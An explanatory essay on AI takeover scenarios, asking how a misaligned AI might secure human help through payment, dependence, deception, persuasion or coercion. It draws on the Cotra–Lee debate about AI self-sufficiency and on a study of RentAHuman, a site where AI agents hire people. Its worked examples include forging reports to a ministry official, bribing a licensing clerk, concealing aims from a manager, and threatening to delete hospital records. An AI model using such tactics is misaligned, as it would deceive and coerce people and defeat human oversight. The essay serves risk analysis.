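# Paying, Employing or Deceiving People versus Persuading Them in AI Takeover Scenarios

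## Why an AI seeking power would need people

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain power over humanity that people did not intend to give and cannot take back. It need not involve human extinction. Takeover scenarios usually involve a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. No takeover has happened, and researchers disagree widely about whether one could, including about the role people would play. Software can do little in the physical world by itself, so a system trying to take power would probably need human help, at least at first. It might get that help by paying people, being useful to them, deceiving them, threatening them or persuading them.

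Developers train an AI to succeed at tasks rather than writing its aims by hand, and they cannot yet reliably check which aims the training has produced. Having more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off would help a system reach almost any long-term aim, so seeking power could be useful even to a system that nobody built to seek it. For this to become dangerous, the system would also have to be very capable, and people would have to let it act with little supervision. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, sees the second condition in the developers' plans. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to use AI systems more and more in their safety work. Checking everything those systems produce slows progress, but if people stop checking, they may give the systems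 the power to take over.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has put the likelihood of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, according to the First Things essay *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing*. The essay's author doubts that AI will ever replicate human thought. Estimates like Hinton's are personal judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against.

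### What software cannot do by itself

An AI system acts through computers. It can write, calculate, send messages, run programs and operate any machine connected to a network. But it cannot do much of the physical work that keeps it running, such as replacing failed chips, repairing cooling systems, and fueling and repairing power stations. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) described the work that an AI population would have to take over if no people were left to do it. To stay switched on, the AI population would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace its power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power sources for them. People do much of this work today, in many places at once.

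Other limits come from law and custom, and better robots would not remove them. Courts and registries generally do not recognise an AI system as a legal person, so any land, shares or bank accounts it uses must be held by a person or a company with human officers. Banks and employers check identities, sometimes with a passport and a live video call. An AI might pass some of these checks with forgeries, but a real person with genuine papers is much less likely to fail them. Official permission is even harder to imitate. A building permit, an export licence or an order to troops has force because an official issued it, so an AI that drafted one would still need the official to sign it.

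These legal limits hold only while somebody enforces them. An AI with enough force could build without a permit. Until then, the lack of a required signature can stop a project, just as the lack of an electrician can.

### Three kinds of cooperation

Cooperation here means anything a person does, or refrains from doing, that helps the AI's plan, whether or not the person knows about the plan. A single data centre can illustrate all three kinds of cooperation.

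- **Doing a task.** A technician replaces a failed power unit, or a courier delivers a crate of servers.
- **Granting access or authority.** An administrator gives the AI a password, or a board of directors lets it approve purchases without a second signature.
- **Not interfering.** An engineer notices odd entries in a log and lets them pass, or a regulator with the power to close the site leaves it open.

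The difference matters because each kind of help has to come from different people. Almost anyone with the right skills can do a task, so if one person refused, an AI could ask another. Access and authority can come only from those who hold them, who may be a handful of people, most of them trained to be careful. Non-interference requires no action, but it has to come from everyone who is able to stop the plan, so one determined objector in the right position could end it.

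Machines also replace the technician, the board and the regulator at different speeds. A robot that can change a power unit removes the need for the technician, but the AI would still need the board's signature, and the regulator could still close the site.

### When could AI do without people?

Cotra has forecast when AI might no longer need human labour. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that sustain them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. The definition covers what companies have built and installed as well as what the AI is capable of. If people died while they were still running the power stations by hand, an AI able in principle to run them through robots might lose its electricity before it had built the robots. Cotra expects any gap between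 having the ability and having the equipment to be short, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. In January 2026, she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036.

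Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has followed self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks this is far too soon. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave less than a 10 percent chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years. His median was fifty years, in the 2070s, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

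Lee first argues from experience that robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw a small wheeled robot deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that such machines looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 percent of cases correctly a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take. Work in the physical world needs capital, factories, permits and repair crews, and Lee expects humanoid robots to need them too. He estimates that it would take another ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired machines.

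Lee also thinks the prototype itself is a long way off. The human hand is full of touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking up an object without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. A robot would also have to be durable, because one that wears out an elbow motor in a week is not worth buying when a human body works for decades. Lee points out that for most jobs, a simpler machine bolted to the floor does 90 percent of the work more cheaply, with a person carrying the parts over to it. He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and to keep hiring people for the rest. Those people would have to be spread around the world, since a mine in Chile needs somebody on site.

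Lee's last argument is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra answers that robots are not very useful today mainly because of their poor software, and that their hardware is a smaller limitation. If so, better AI would make existing robots far more valuable, and manufacturers are already increasing production. She also argues that AI could acquire unwritten knowledge in two ways. Companies will train AI systems on the work of skilled chip workers because doing so is profitable, especially since TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, cannot expand fast enough to meet demand. A sufficiently intelligent system could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial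 and error. She argues that general-purpose robots could produce the thousands of obscure supplies further up the chain, for which nobody has much reason to build a special machine. She also describes a path without humanoid robots, in which very advanced AI directs laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

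The two disagree less about when AI will be intelligent enough than their dates suggest. Lee had written beforehand that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. They disagree mostly about how long it would take to build, install and repair millions of robot bodies.

### Robots in late 2026

Lee said he would move towards an earlier date if there were more and better humanoid robots, and especially if they were cheaper and easier to repair. The number has risen. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments in the first half of the year above 22,000 and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. According to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the same half-year and raised its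 forecast for 2030 to more than 750,000. In April, IDC (2026) had expected about 510,000.

The new forecast is close to a doubling every year from 50,000. If that rate continued, manufacturers would have built a total of 100 million robots, Lee's lower figure, by about the end of 2036, which fits Cotra's timetable much better than Lee's. But a decade of unbroken doubling is a lot to assume, and the total includes every robot built, many of which may not last long enough to join a workforce.

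Most of these robots do not yet do the work that an AI population would depend on. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of shipments went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19 percent to service and guidance, 13 percent to manufacturing, and 5 percent to warehousing and logistics. A rival count in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent. Counting Counterpoint's service robots as commercial does not explain the gap, because together with its factory and warehouse robots they make up only 37 percent. On either count, a shipment to a factory shows only that somebody bought a robot for the work, not that the robot does it well.

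Robots still fall short of human workers in figures from Chinese factories that 古月 (2026) collected for the business site Caijing in *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*. One manufacturer's display showed its robots producing 50 to 70 percent of a human worker's standard output. Advanced robotic hands with touch sensing cost from over 100,000 yuan to several hundred thousand, and in continuous industrial use they last from a few weeks to two or three months. Even a robot that performs each movement correctly 99 percent of the time gets through ten in a row only about 90 percent of the time, and a hundred in a row about 37 percent of the time. A robot may also stop when a box is a few centimetres out of place, a change that a human worker adjusts to at a glance.

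Progress is easier to misjudge outside the factory. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a room arranged to suit the robot. The American company Figure published results from a more informative test in September. It sent its humanoids into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed 56 percent of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure gave no credit for part of a task and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure, according to a Chinese account of the test, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots had practised these three chores elsewhere, so the test shows how they handled new homes and objects, but not how they would handle a new kind of job.

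In the same test, a model that Figure trained on the same chores, but without its large collection of human behaviour data, completed only 9 percent of the trials. Better training accounts for the whole difference, as we would expect if Cotra is right about robot software. But the hands that wear out within weeks support Lee's view. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, calls the remaining problem the "last few millimetres", the point at which a machine touches something and has to judge force and contact. He expects a solution in one to three years, though he has a financial interest in that forecast because his company sells robots.

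### The years in between

Whatever the date, an AI would need people for fewer tasks as machines take over physical jobs. Once a population of AIs could maintain and enlarge itself, human labour would be useful to it but not necessary, and the main thing people could still offer would be not to interfere. How an AI might win cooperation therefore matters most before that point, a period that may last less than ten years by Cotra's forecast and most of a lifetime by Lee's.

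Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and keep it while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. They could not kill everyone at that stage without destroying themselves too. She also points out that they could end this dependence by manipulating or coercing some people into providing the infrastructure the systems lack, perhaps in secret.

The kind of person an AI needs would change over time. Cotra and Lee both take seriously a stage at which AI supplies all the expertise and people supply only physical labor, wearing cameras and earpieces and following step-by-step instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. The two disagree about how few people this arrangement would need, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of AI production, job by job,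 and track how the number falls. She argues that once it is small enough, a few coerced people or willing defectors become important to any takeover scenario. Lee also doubts that people would put up with working this way, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

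## Four ways to get a person's help, and how to tell them apart

Until machines can repair one another, an AI seeking power would need people like the technician who changes the failed power unit and the official who signs the export licence. Philosophers' standard explanation of action, the belief–desire account, helps to sort the reasons these two might have for helping. On this account, usually traced to David Hume, a person acts because they want something and believe that the action will bring it about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly describes human agency as the pursuit of objectives guided by models of the world. In Carlsmith's example, you want to travel to New York, so you buy a flight, check when it leaves and get up early to pack. You would not buy the ticket if you didn't want to go, or if you wrongly believed that the airport had closed.

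Suppose an AI wants a data-centre technician to connect an extra server and leave it out of the records. The technician would normally refuse, because the company forbids it and the technician has nothing to gain. The AI might offer 2,000 dollars. It might send a message in the manager's name saying that the company has approved the work. It might convince the technician, over months of conversation, that AI systems ought to be free of company control. Or the technician might find the server already running, learn that the local hospitals now rely on it, and decide not to unplug it. In each case the server runs unrecorded, but the technician's reason differs, and so does what would change the technician's mind.

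The belief–desire account leaves a lot out. People also act from habit or panic, and a smoker can accept a doctor's warning, want to live, and still light another cigarette. The account works best for deliberate choices, such as handing over a password, and less well for lapses such as an engineer ignoring an odd log entry because it is nearly time to go home.

### What each route changes

Payment means getting someone to act by offering money, goods or a promised reward, without changing their convictions or values. The technician already wanted money, so the AI only has to offer it in return for help with the server. A technician who dislikes AI and thinks the request is improper may still take the 2,000 dollars.

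Dependence means that people keep an AI running because they would lose too much by stopping it. Nobody has to make an offer, and the AI need not even mention what people would lose. Payment usually gets someone to do something extra, whereas dependence mostly keeps people from ending something they would otherwise have ended. It is therefore especially useful when an AI needs people not to interfere, since paying everyone able to stop the plan would be expensive.

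Deception means getting someone to act by creating or maintaining a false belief about who is asking, what the act does or what the AI intends. It changes the facts available to the person. The forged message from the manager is an outright lie, but an AI can also deceive by concealment, withholding facts without stating anything false. A work order might correctly list the server's model number and rack position but leave out what the server is for. A technician who follows that order is an unwitting helper, a person who advances a plan without knowing it exists.

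Persuasion here means getting someone to help by changing their convictions or values, such as their view of whether the AI deserves power or whether the act is right. The ordinary meaning is broader and includes persuading a friend to catch an earlier train.

Coercion, getting someone to act by threatening harm, is a fifth route. Like payment, it doesn't change the person's convictions. A technician who gives in to blackmail still thinks that connecting the server is wrong. The comparison can leave coercion out because, if an AI can manage without persuasion by using the other three routes, coercion only gives it one more way to do so. Coercion may still be likely, and dependence can turn into it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that threats can be implied as well as explicit, and people with little bargaining power may make choices to stay in favour with those who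 have more. Hospitals depend on an AI if they keep it running because they would otherwise lose their patient records. The AI coerces them if it threatens to delete the records when anyone tries to switch it off.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between coercion and manipulation helps to sort all five. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options unchanged and distorts how the person chooses among them. Payment and dependence are like coercion in this respect, since they change what will actually happen to the technician after a yes or a no. Deception and persuasion can work without changing the options, by affecting how the technician sees them or how much each one matters.

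### Force, money and belief in older theories

In *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith described three kinds of power that make people submit. Condign power uses punishment or the threat of it, compensatory power buys submission, and conditioned power wins submission by shaping belief. *How Power Influences Decision-Makers’ Investment Behavior* summarises his examples. Condign power includes social punishments, such as a verbal attack that destroys someone's standing in the community. Under compensatory power, an employee submits to a boss in return for wages, or someone submits to a lobby in return for a bribe. A politician uses conditioned power when a speech convinces listeners that accepting the politician's leadership is right.

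Conditioned power is close to persuasion in the narrow sense. *The rule of three*, Athenarium's essay on Galbraith's book, quotes the observation that people whose belief has been won think they submit because of their own moral or social sense. Besides argument, Galbraith had in mind advertising and the slower effect of schools and patriotic ceremonies, which children absorb without noticing that anyone is influencing them.

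The sociologist Amitai Etzioni asked why the lower ranks of an organisation do as they are told. His book *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* classifies power by the means it uses. Coercive power uses physical force, remunerative power uses material rewards such as wages, and normative power uses symbolic rewards such as esteem and acceptance. According to OpenStax's *How do power bases work in organizational life?*, normative power rests on members' belief that the organisation has a right to govern their behaviour. If an AI took the organisation's place, persuasion would have to create this kind of belief.

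| Route | What it changes | Galbraith's term | Etzioni's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The rewards on offer | Compensatory power | Remunerative power |
| Dependence | The cost of stopping | No separate term | No separate term |
| Deception | The facts available | No separate term | No separate term |
| Persuasion | Convictions and values | Conditioned power | Normative power |
| Coercion | The harm that follows refusal | Condign power | Coercive power |

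Etzioni also classified the attitude of the person who complies as alienative (strongly hostile), calculative (mildly positive or negative) or moral (strongly committed). Three of the nine combinations of power and attitude are much more common than the rest, because the kind of power suits the attitude. Coercive compliance combines force with hostility, as in a prison. Utilitarian compliance combines pay with a calculative attitude, and normative compliance combines symbolic rewards with commitment, as between a church and its parishioners.

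This matching limits how well payment works. Etzioni argued that pay is partly wasted on highly alienated people, who are inclined to disobey whatever the consequences for them, and on highly committed people, who would do the work for symbolic rewards alone. Payment doesn't change a person's convictions, but those convictions still affect whether the offer works. If Etzioni is right, an AI that pays for help doesn't need its helpers to like it, but it would do badly with people who hate it.

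Mixing the methods can also backfire. Etzioni thought that two kinds of power tend to neutralise each other when an organisation applies both to the same people, and cited the sociologist Robert Merton's research on American war bonds. Merton asked 978 people whether it was a good idea to give things to people who bought bonds, and half were opposed in principle. One very successful drive left out the financial case for the bonds and appealed only to patriotism. But there are counterexamples. A church has more power over a priest, whom it pays, than over an ordinary parishioner, and a trade union that meets its members' social as well as economic needs has more control over them than one that looks after only their wages. Etzioni concluded that the tendency is real but that nobody had yet established its extent. An AI could avoid most of the problem by paying some people and converting others.

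Neither scheme has a separate category for dependence. Etzioni counts services among material rewards, so a supplier that threatened to withdraw its service would be using remunerative power. But remunerative power is used to get someone to follow instructions, and a hospital can depend on an AI that has never told it to do anything.

Deception is missing for a different reason. Etzioni defines compliance to include the obeying person's attitude towards the power behind the instruction. A technician who follows a message that an AI forged in a manager's name has an attitude towards the manager but none towards the AI. Galbraith came closer to describing deception when he wrote that power reaches its supreme expression when people do not know that anyone is controlling them. But that description does not distinguish a citizen whose schooling has shaped their loyalties from a courier whose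 loyalties are unchanged and who does not know what is in the box.

The sociologist Dennis Wrong gave trickery its own category, dividing power into force, manipulation and persuasion. *Metamorphoses of Power* (Nederveen Pieterse, 2005) compares his scheme with Galbraith's and adds that fraud and manipulation can be seen as covert forms of persuasion. That may be harmless in a general theory of power, but if every forged message counts as persuasion, we cannot ask whether an AI could take power without changing anyone's convictions.

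### Why changing a belief is not enough

Defining persuasion as changing beliefs would have the same fault. The technician who trusts the forged message has acquired a new belief, and so has the technician who accepts the 2,000 dollars, since the offer works only on someone who expects the money to arrive. The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven included such beliefs in their list of the bases of power. According to Andrews University's *French & Raven Power Taxonomy*, reward power works because people want rewards they believe the other party controls, and coercive power depends on a similar belief about punishments. On the belief–desire account, every deliberate act rests on some belief about what it will achieve, so almost any influence on what people choose to do will involve their beliefs.

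Research on AI often defines persuasion broadly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. The study defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. It treats coercion separately because coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices.

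These definitions suit the study's aim of measuring how far a chatbot with a hidden goal could move people on questions of public policy, finance and health. The study recorded changes in both belief and behaviour and called the result persuasive efficacy, whether the chatbot had used honest arguments or manipulative ones. For a takeover scenario, though, the definition of persuasion is too broad. Read literally, it would count an AI that paid a courier as persuading them. It also makes a high score ambiguous, because a participant might have changed their mind about what an investment will earn or about what the government ought to do. Only the second comes close to the kind of conviction that matters here.

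A more useful distinction is between everyday beliefs about a task and convictions about whether the AI should be helped. Everyday beliefs include who sent the parcel, what the switch does and when the money will come. Convictions are about whether the AI has any right to what it asks for, or whether helping it would be a betrayal. Payment and deception can work entirely through everyday beliefs. Dependence can too, since people need only know what they would lose.

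Everyday beliefs are usually easier to change than beliefs about whether AI should rule. People routinely act on labels, invoices and work orders without investigating them, and an AI never has to mention AI rule to a courier. To persuade someone that AI should rule, it has to raise the subject, which would make most people stop and think and lead some to report it. But an everyday belief is of little use beyond the task it belongs to. An AI that deceives a technician about one server must deceive them again for the next task. A convert might take on new tasks without a new deception for each, and might recruit friends.

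The routes also differ in what would end the help. A phone call to the real manager would expose the forged message, a frozen bank account would stop the payments, and a second supplier would weaken the hospitals' dependence. None of these would necessarily stop a technician who believes in the cause. So we can ask whether a helper would carry on if they learned who was asking and why, and whether they would carry on if the reward or service disappeared. If both answers are yes, and nobody is threatening them, they are probably helping out of conviction. The answers are guesses, and people are often wrong about themselves, but investigators can sometimes check by telling the helper the truth.

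### Where the line blurs

Philosophers have mostly worked on a related question, how to tell manipulation from honest influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual contrast. Manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion gives them honest arguments, so that they authentically endorse what they come to believe. The report notes that researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction in practice. The distinction also classifies influence by how it works, whereas this section classifies it by what it changes. An AI could win a convert with sound arguments or with months of flattery, and both would be persuasion in the narrow sense.

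The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories of manipulation into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and people commonly call them manipulative. The second family defines manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, so a tricked person may end up with a false belief, or with guilt or fear that does not fit the situation. But peer pressure can work without trickery, so the third family defines manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Some philosophers count either trickery or such pressure as manipulation, which leaves open what the two have in common.

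The line between everyday beliefs and convictions is hardest to draw in cases of deception, because a false belief about the facts can support a conviction. For example, a chatbot might tell the technician that it will suffer terribly if the server stays unplugged, when it has no reason to think so. The technician feels pity and comes to believe that people owe AI systems their freedom. It makes sense to record both the deception and the change of conviction it caused.

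A false claim can also change someone's view of a single act without changing their values. If the technician wrongly believes that the server will keep a hospital running, connecting it will seem right by the standards they already hold. Such cases are best counted as deception. Persuasion changes those standards, or the technician's view of what people owe the AI.

Affection is harder to classify. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrated manipulation as pressure with a doctor who makes it clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug will be upsetting. The patient is still unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Someone fond of a chatbot might do it a favour for the same reason. Etzioni would call that normative power, since acceptance is a symbolic reward. If the person still thinks the favour is wrong, the chatbot's approval works much like pay, and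 its threatened displeasure like mild coercion. If fondness has led the person to think that the chatbot ought to have what it wants, their convictions have changed.

Some influences fit none of the four routes. The encyclopedia's discussion of nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, includes some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, so neither gives the patient a false belief, and neither changes the patient's values or the rewards on offer. An AI that drafts documents for busy people could make many such choices of wording, always in its own favour.

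A single plan can also use different routes on different people. Nederveen Pieterse notes that in Galbraith's scheme economic power can buy propaganda. An AI that hired an advertising agency to campaign for AI rights would be paying the agency and trying to persuade the public, so it is safer to classify each helper separately than to give the whole plan one label.

### Five cases

A courier drives a sealed parcel across town for the usual fee. The parcel holds computer chips that an AI has bought through a front company. The courier makes the trip for the money, and concealment matters only if the courier would have refused on learning what the chips were for. Concealment takes the AI very little effort, because couriers do not normally ask what is in a parcel. Nobody has told this courier anything false. The courier is an unwitting helper with no views about the AI.

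Suppose an AI offers a clerk in a licensing office a year's salary to approve an application that should fail, and says openly that it is an AI and what it wants the licence for. The clerk knows that approving it is wrong, but approves it anyway. The clerk's only new belief is that the money will come, so this is the clearest example of paying for help without persuasion. The arrangement is fragile, since the clerk may confess out of guilt or demand more money. If the AI later threatens to reveal the bribe, the case becomes one of coercion. The case also changes if the clerk begins to argue that the rules were foolish. People often justify what they have already done, and an AI could benefit from that change of heart without having planned it.

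The manager is the hardest of the five to classify. For two years an AI has advised the manager on what stock to buy. The advice has made money, and the manager now follows it without checking. French and Raven called this expert power, where people comply because they believe someone has special knowledge. The manager holds an ordinary belief that the AI is competent, and its record supports that belief. If going back to human buyers would now cost the company a lot, the manager also depends on the AI.

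If the AI is misaligned, though, the manager is wrong about what it intends. An AI that knowingly leaves that mistake uncorrected is deceiving the manager by concealment, even if all its recommendations are sound. The same is true of any misaligned AI whose helpers think it is an ordinary tool, so most takeover scenarios will involve concealment.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation (2025)* discusses the indifference view, on which an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. This gives us a further test for the manager's case. We don't have to find out what an AI intends, because we can ask instead what function its way of influencing people serves. Advice that explains why demand will fall gives the manager reasons, but advice selected because managers who receive it stop checking does not give them reasons, even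 if it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar tactic, which is making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours.

None of this is persuasion yet. The manager might think the AI is an excellent buyer and still be horrified at the idea of letting it run the company. The AI would have persuaded the manager if he or she went from thinking that it predicts sales well to thinking that it has a right to decide. It can be hard to tell which of these a manager believes after a year of not needing to make a decision.

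An official at an energy ministry receives forged engineering reports that the national grid will fail within hours unless the AI takes direct control of the substations. The official signs the order. Under the definitions that Akbulut and colleagues use, this is deception and therefore also a kind of persuasion, while under the narrower definition it is only deception. The official already believed that preventing a blackout can justify emergency powers, and the forgery added the false belief that a blackout was imminent. When the real engineers call, we expect the official to try to withdraw the order, though the AI may no longer allow it. If the official learns of the forgery and still maintains that the AI should keep control, something else must explain this, perhaps a conviction formed since or fear of admitting the mistake.

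A volunteer who already thinks AI systems would govern better than people writes to one offering to help. The AI replies with an address and a list of parts to collect. It doesn't pay or lie to the volunteer. The volunteer acts from conviction, but the AI did not create that conviction in this exchange, so it has not persuaded them. It has only told them which parts to collect and where to find them. If the volunteer had formed the view during long conversations with the same AI, the AI would have persuaded them then, before either mentioned a task.

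## Paying people, from single tasks to standing jobs and promises

The volunteer who collects parts out of conviction does a job that many people would do for a fee. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that we get our dinner by appealing to the butcher's and the baker's own advantage, without mentioning our needs. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that people with conflicting aims can still trade, because they have to agree only on what changes hands. They can therefore serve purposes that they don't share and may never learn. A vegetarian roofer can mend the roof of a slaughterhouse. Similarly, the technician who connects a server for 2,000 dollars doesn't have to share or know the purpose it will serve.

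An AI that pays people therefore doesn't need to find sympathisers. But hired helpers have little reason to fix a problem that nobody mentioned, or to stay silent once somebody offers them more to talk.

### Where an AI could get money

The most obvious source of money is the company the AI works for. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment card, and some companies already let them spend company money. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Andon Labs, a safety startup in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000 to open a shop. A misaligned agent in that position could mix its own purchases in with the legitimate ones until an accountant noticed.

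People also give money to AI projects. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent 50,000 dollars in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. An AI could also steal money. In February 2025, hackers took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. An AI with the same skills could steal enough to pay many workers, though investigators would be tracing the coins.

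AI agents have earned little money honestly so far, at least by running shops. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna's shop had made sales but no profit by August. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report from the news site SFGATE, which visited in September and found no customers and mounting losses. An agent called Claudius did worse at first in an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic. It lost money running a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, where staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The Next Web reports that the loss-making weeks largely disappeared after Andon Labs and Anthropic upgraded the model and its tools. A gift shop is a hard test because an AI's advantages lie in work it can do entirely on a computer.

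An AI that has money may also not be free to spend it. Andon Labs staff opened Luna's bank accounts and still approve its significant purchases, according to NBC News. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer in Iran describes trying to register as a worker on a site where AI agents hire people. The site replied that its jobs were not available in that country. Such checks don't test whether the customer is an AI, but they still limit whom an AI can hire. Cryptocurrency gets around some of these checks, but it played little part in the site's early trade. Only 13 of the 303 jobs on offer in February 2026 were priced in it.

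### A marketplace built for AI customers

The site is RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched that month. An AI agent can search its list of people by skill, location and price, post a task, choose a worker and pay. The site holds the payment in escrow until the customer approves the work. People can also post tasks through an ordinary web page.

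Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed all 303 listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February. Of these, 99 had arrived through the connections that the site provides for software. Some of the 99 look automated. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another customer told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the customer's own computer, a mistake more likely to come from a program than a person. But the 99 listings are not a count of AI customers, because a human can post through the same connections and a program that operates a web browser looks like a human visitor. Workers had even less evidence of who was hiring them, since the site labelled the customer "human" on 300 of the 303 listings.

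The median price was 25 dollars per worker, after Mehta and Deshkumar excluded two joke offers of about a million dollars. More than a third of the listings paid less than 10 dollars. At the median price, Luna's budget would have covered 4,000 small tasks. The median covers listings of every kind, although Mehta and Deshkumar's abstract presents it as the price for abusive tasks. Typical prices for abusive tasks ranged from 1 to 60 dollars, depending on the type of abuse.

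They sorted the abusive listings into six classes:

- creating fraudulent accounts
- impersonating someone at work
- gathering information about places and people
- faking popularity on social media
- getting around login checks
- abusing referral bonuses

Information gathering was the largest class, with twelve listings, some of them mundane, such as phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse. They found only hints of an AI agent doing so against its user's wishes, such as a coding assistant's account that offered people small software jobs, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

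Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple rules that check a listing's text, price and number of places for warning signs. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which two human coders had judged 51 abusive and one harmless. The rules would probably do worse on other listings, because they were written after the listings had been labelled and tested on the same ones. The figure of 51 is also hard to reconcile with the counts for the six classes, which add up to only 35. RentAHuman apparently had no screening at the time, and crude offers stayed up until their posters closed them. Even basic rules would have caught many of these offers, though a more careful customer would leave fewer warning signs.

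The amount of work people did is harder to establish. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places. Workers had filled 295 of them, or about 2.4 percent. Mehta and Deshkumar give 0.8 percent in a table and 97.4 percent in their text, which comes from dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 listings. The 97.4 percent figure cannot be right, because only 85 listings were marked assigned, partially filled or completed. Nine listings, mostly for social media activity, accounted for 194 of the 295 filled places. Of the 37 completed listings, 35 had no filled places, so "completed" often meant only that the customer had closed the offer.

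Workers were plentiful, and the median listing drew 29 applications. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof and never heard back. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, earned nothing over two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. Rogers asked for only 5 dollars an hour, but no agent got in touch. He then applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for 10 dollars, and got no reply. An agent called Adi did offer him 110 dollars to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, and when he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours. Some jobs were completed. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more.

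By the summer interest had faded, and people were still the main customers. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Two rival sites were nearly empty. Customers had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings. Removing advertisements and other listings that requested no work left 779. Of these, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, but nobody had verified the labels, and the 72 came from only 20 display names. Three quarters of the 72 were for tasks in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of the listings labelled as human. An AI would be expected to outsource physical tasks, but 30 of the 72 were research errands, many perhaps from the same few customers. YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses.

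Liteplo confirmed in October that most of the listings come from people, many of whom run agents. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a Hungarian artist paid somebody 70 dollars to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Another listing offered 9 euros for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did the task, although the listing gave no reason for it.

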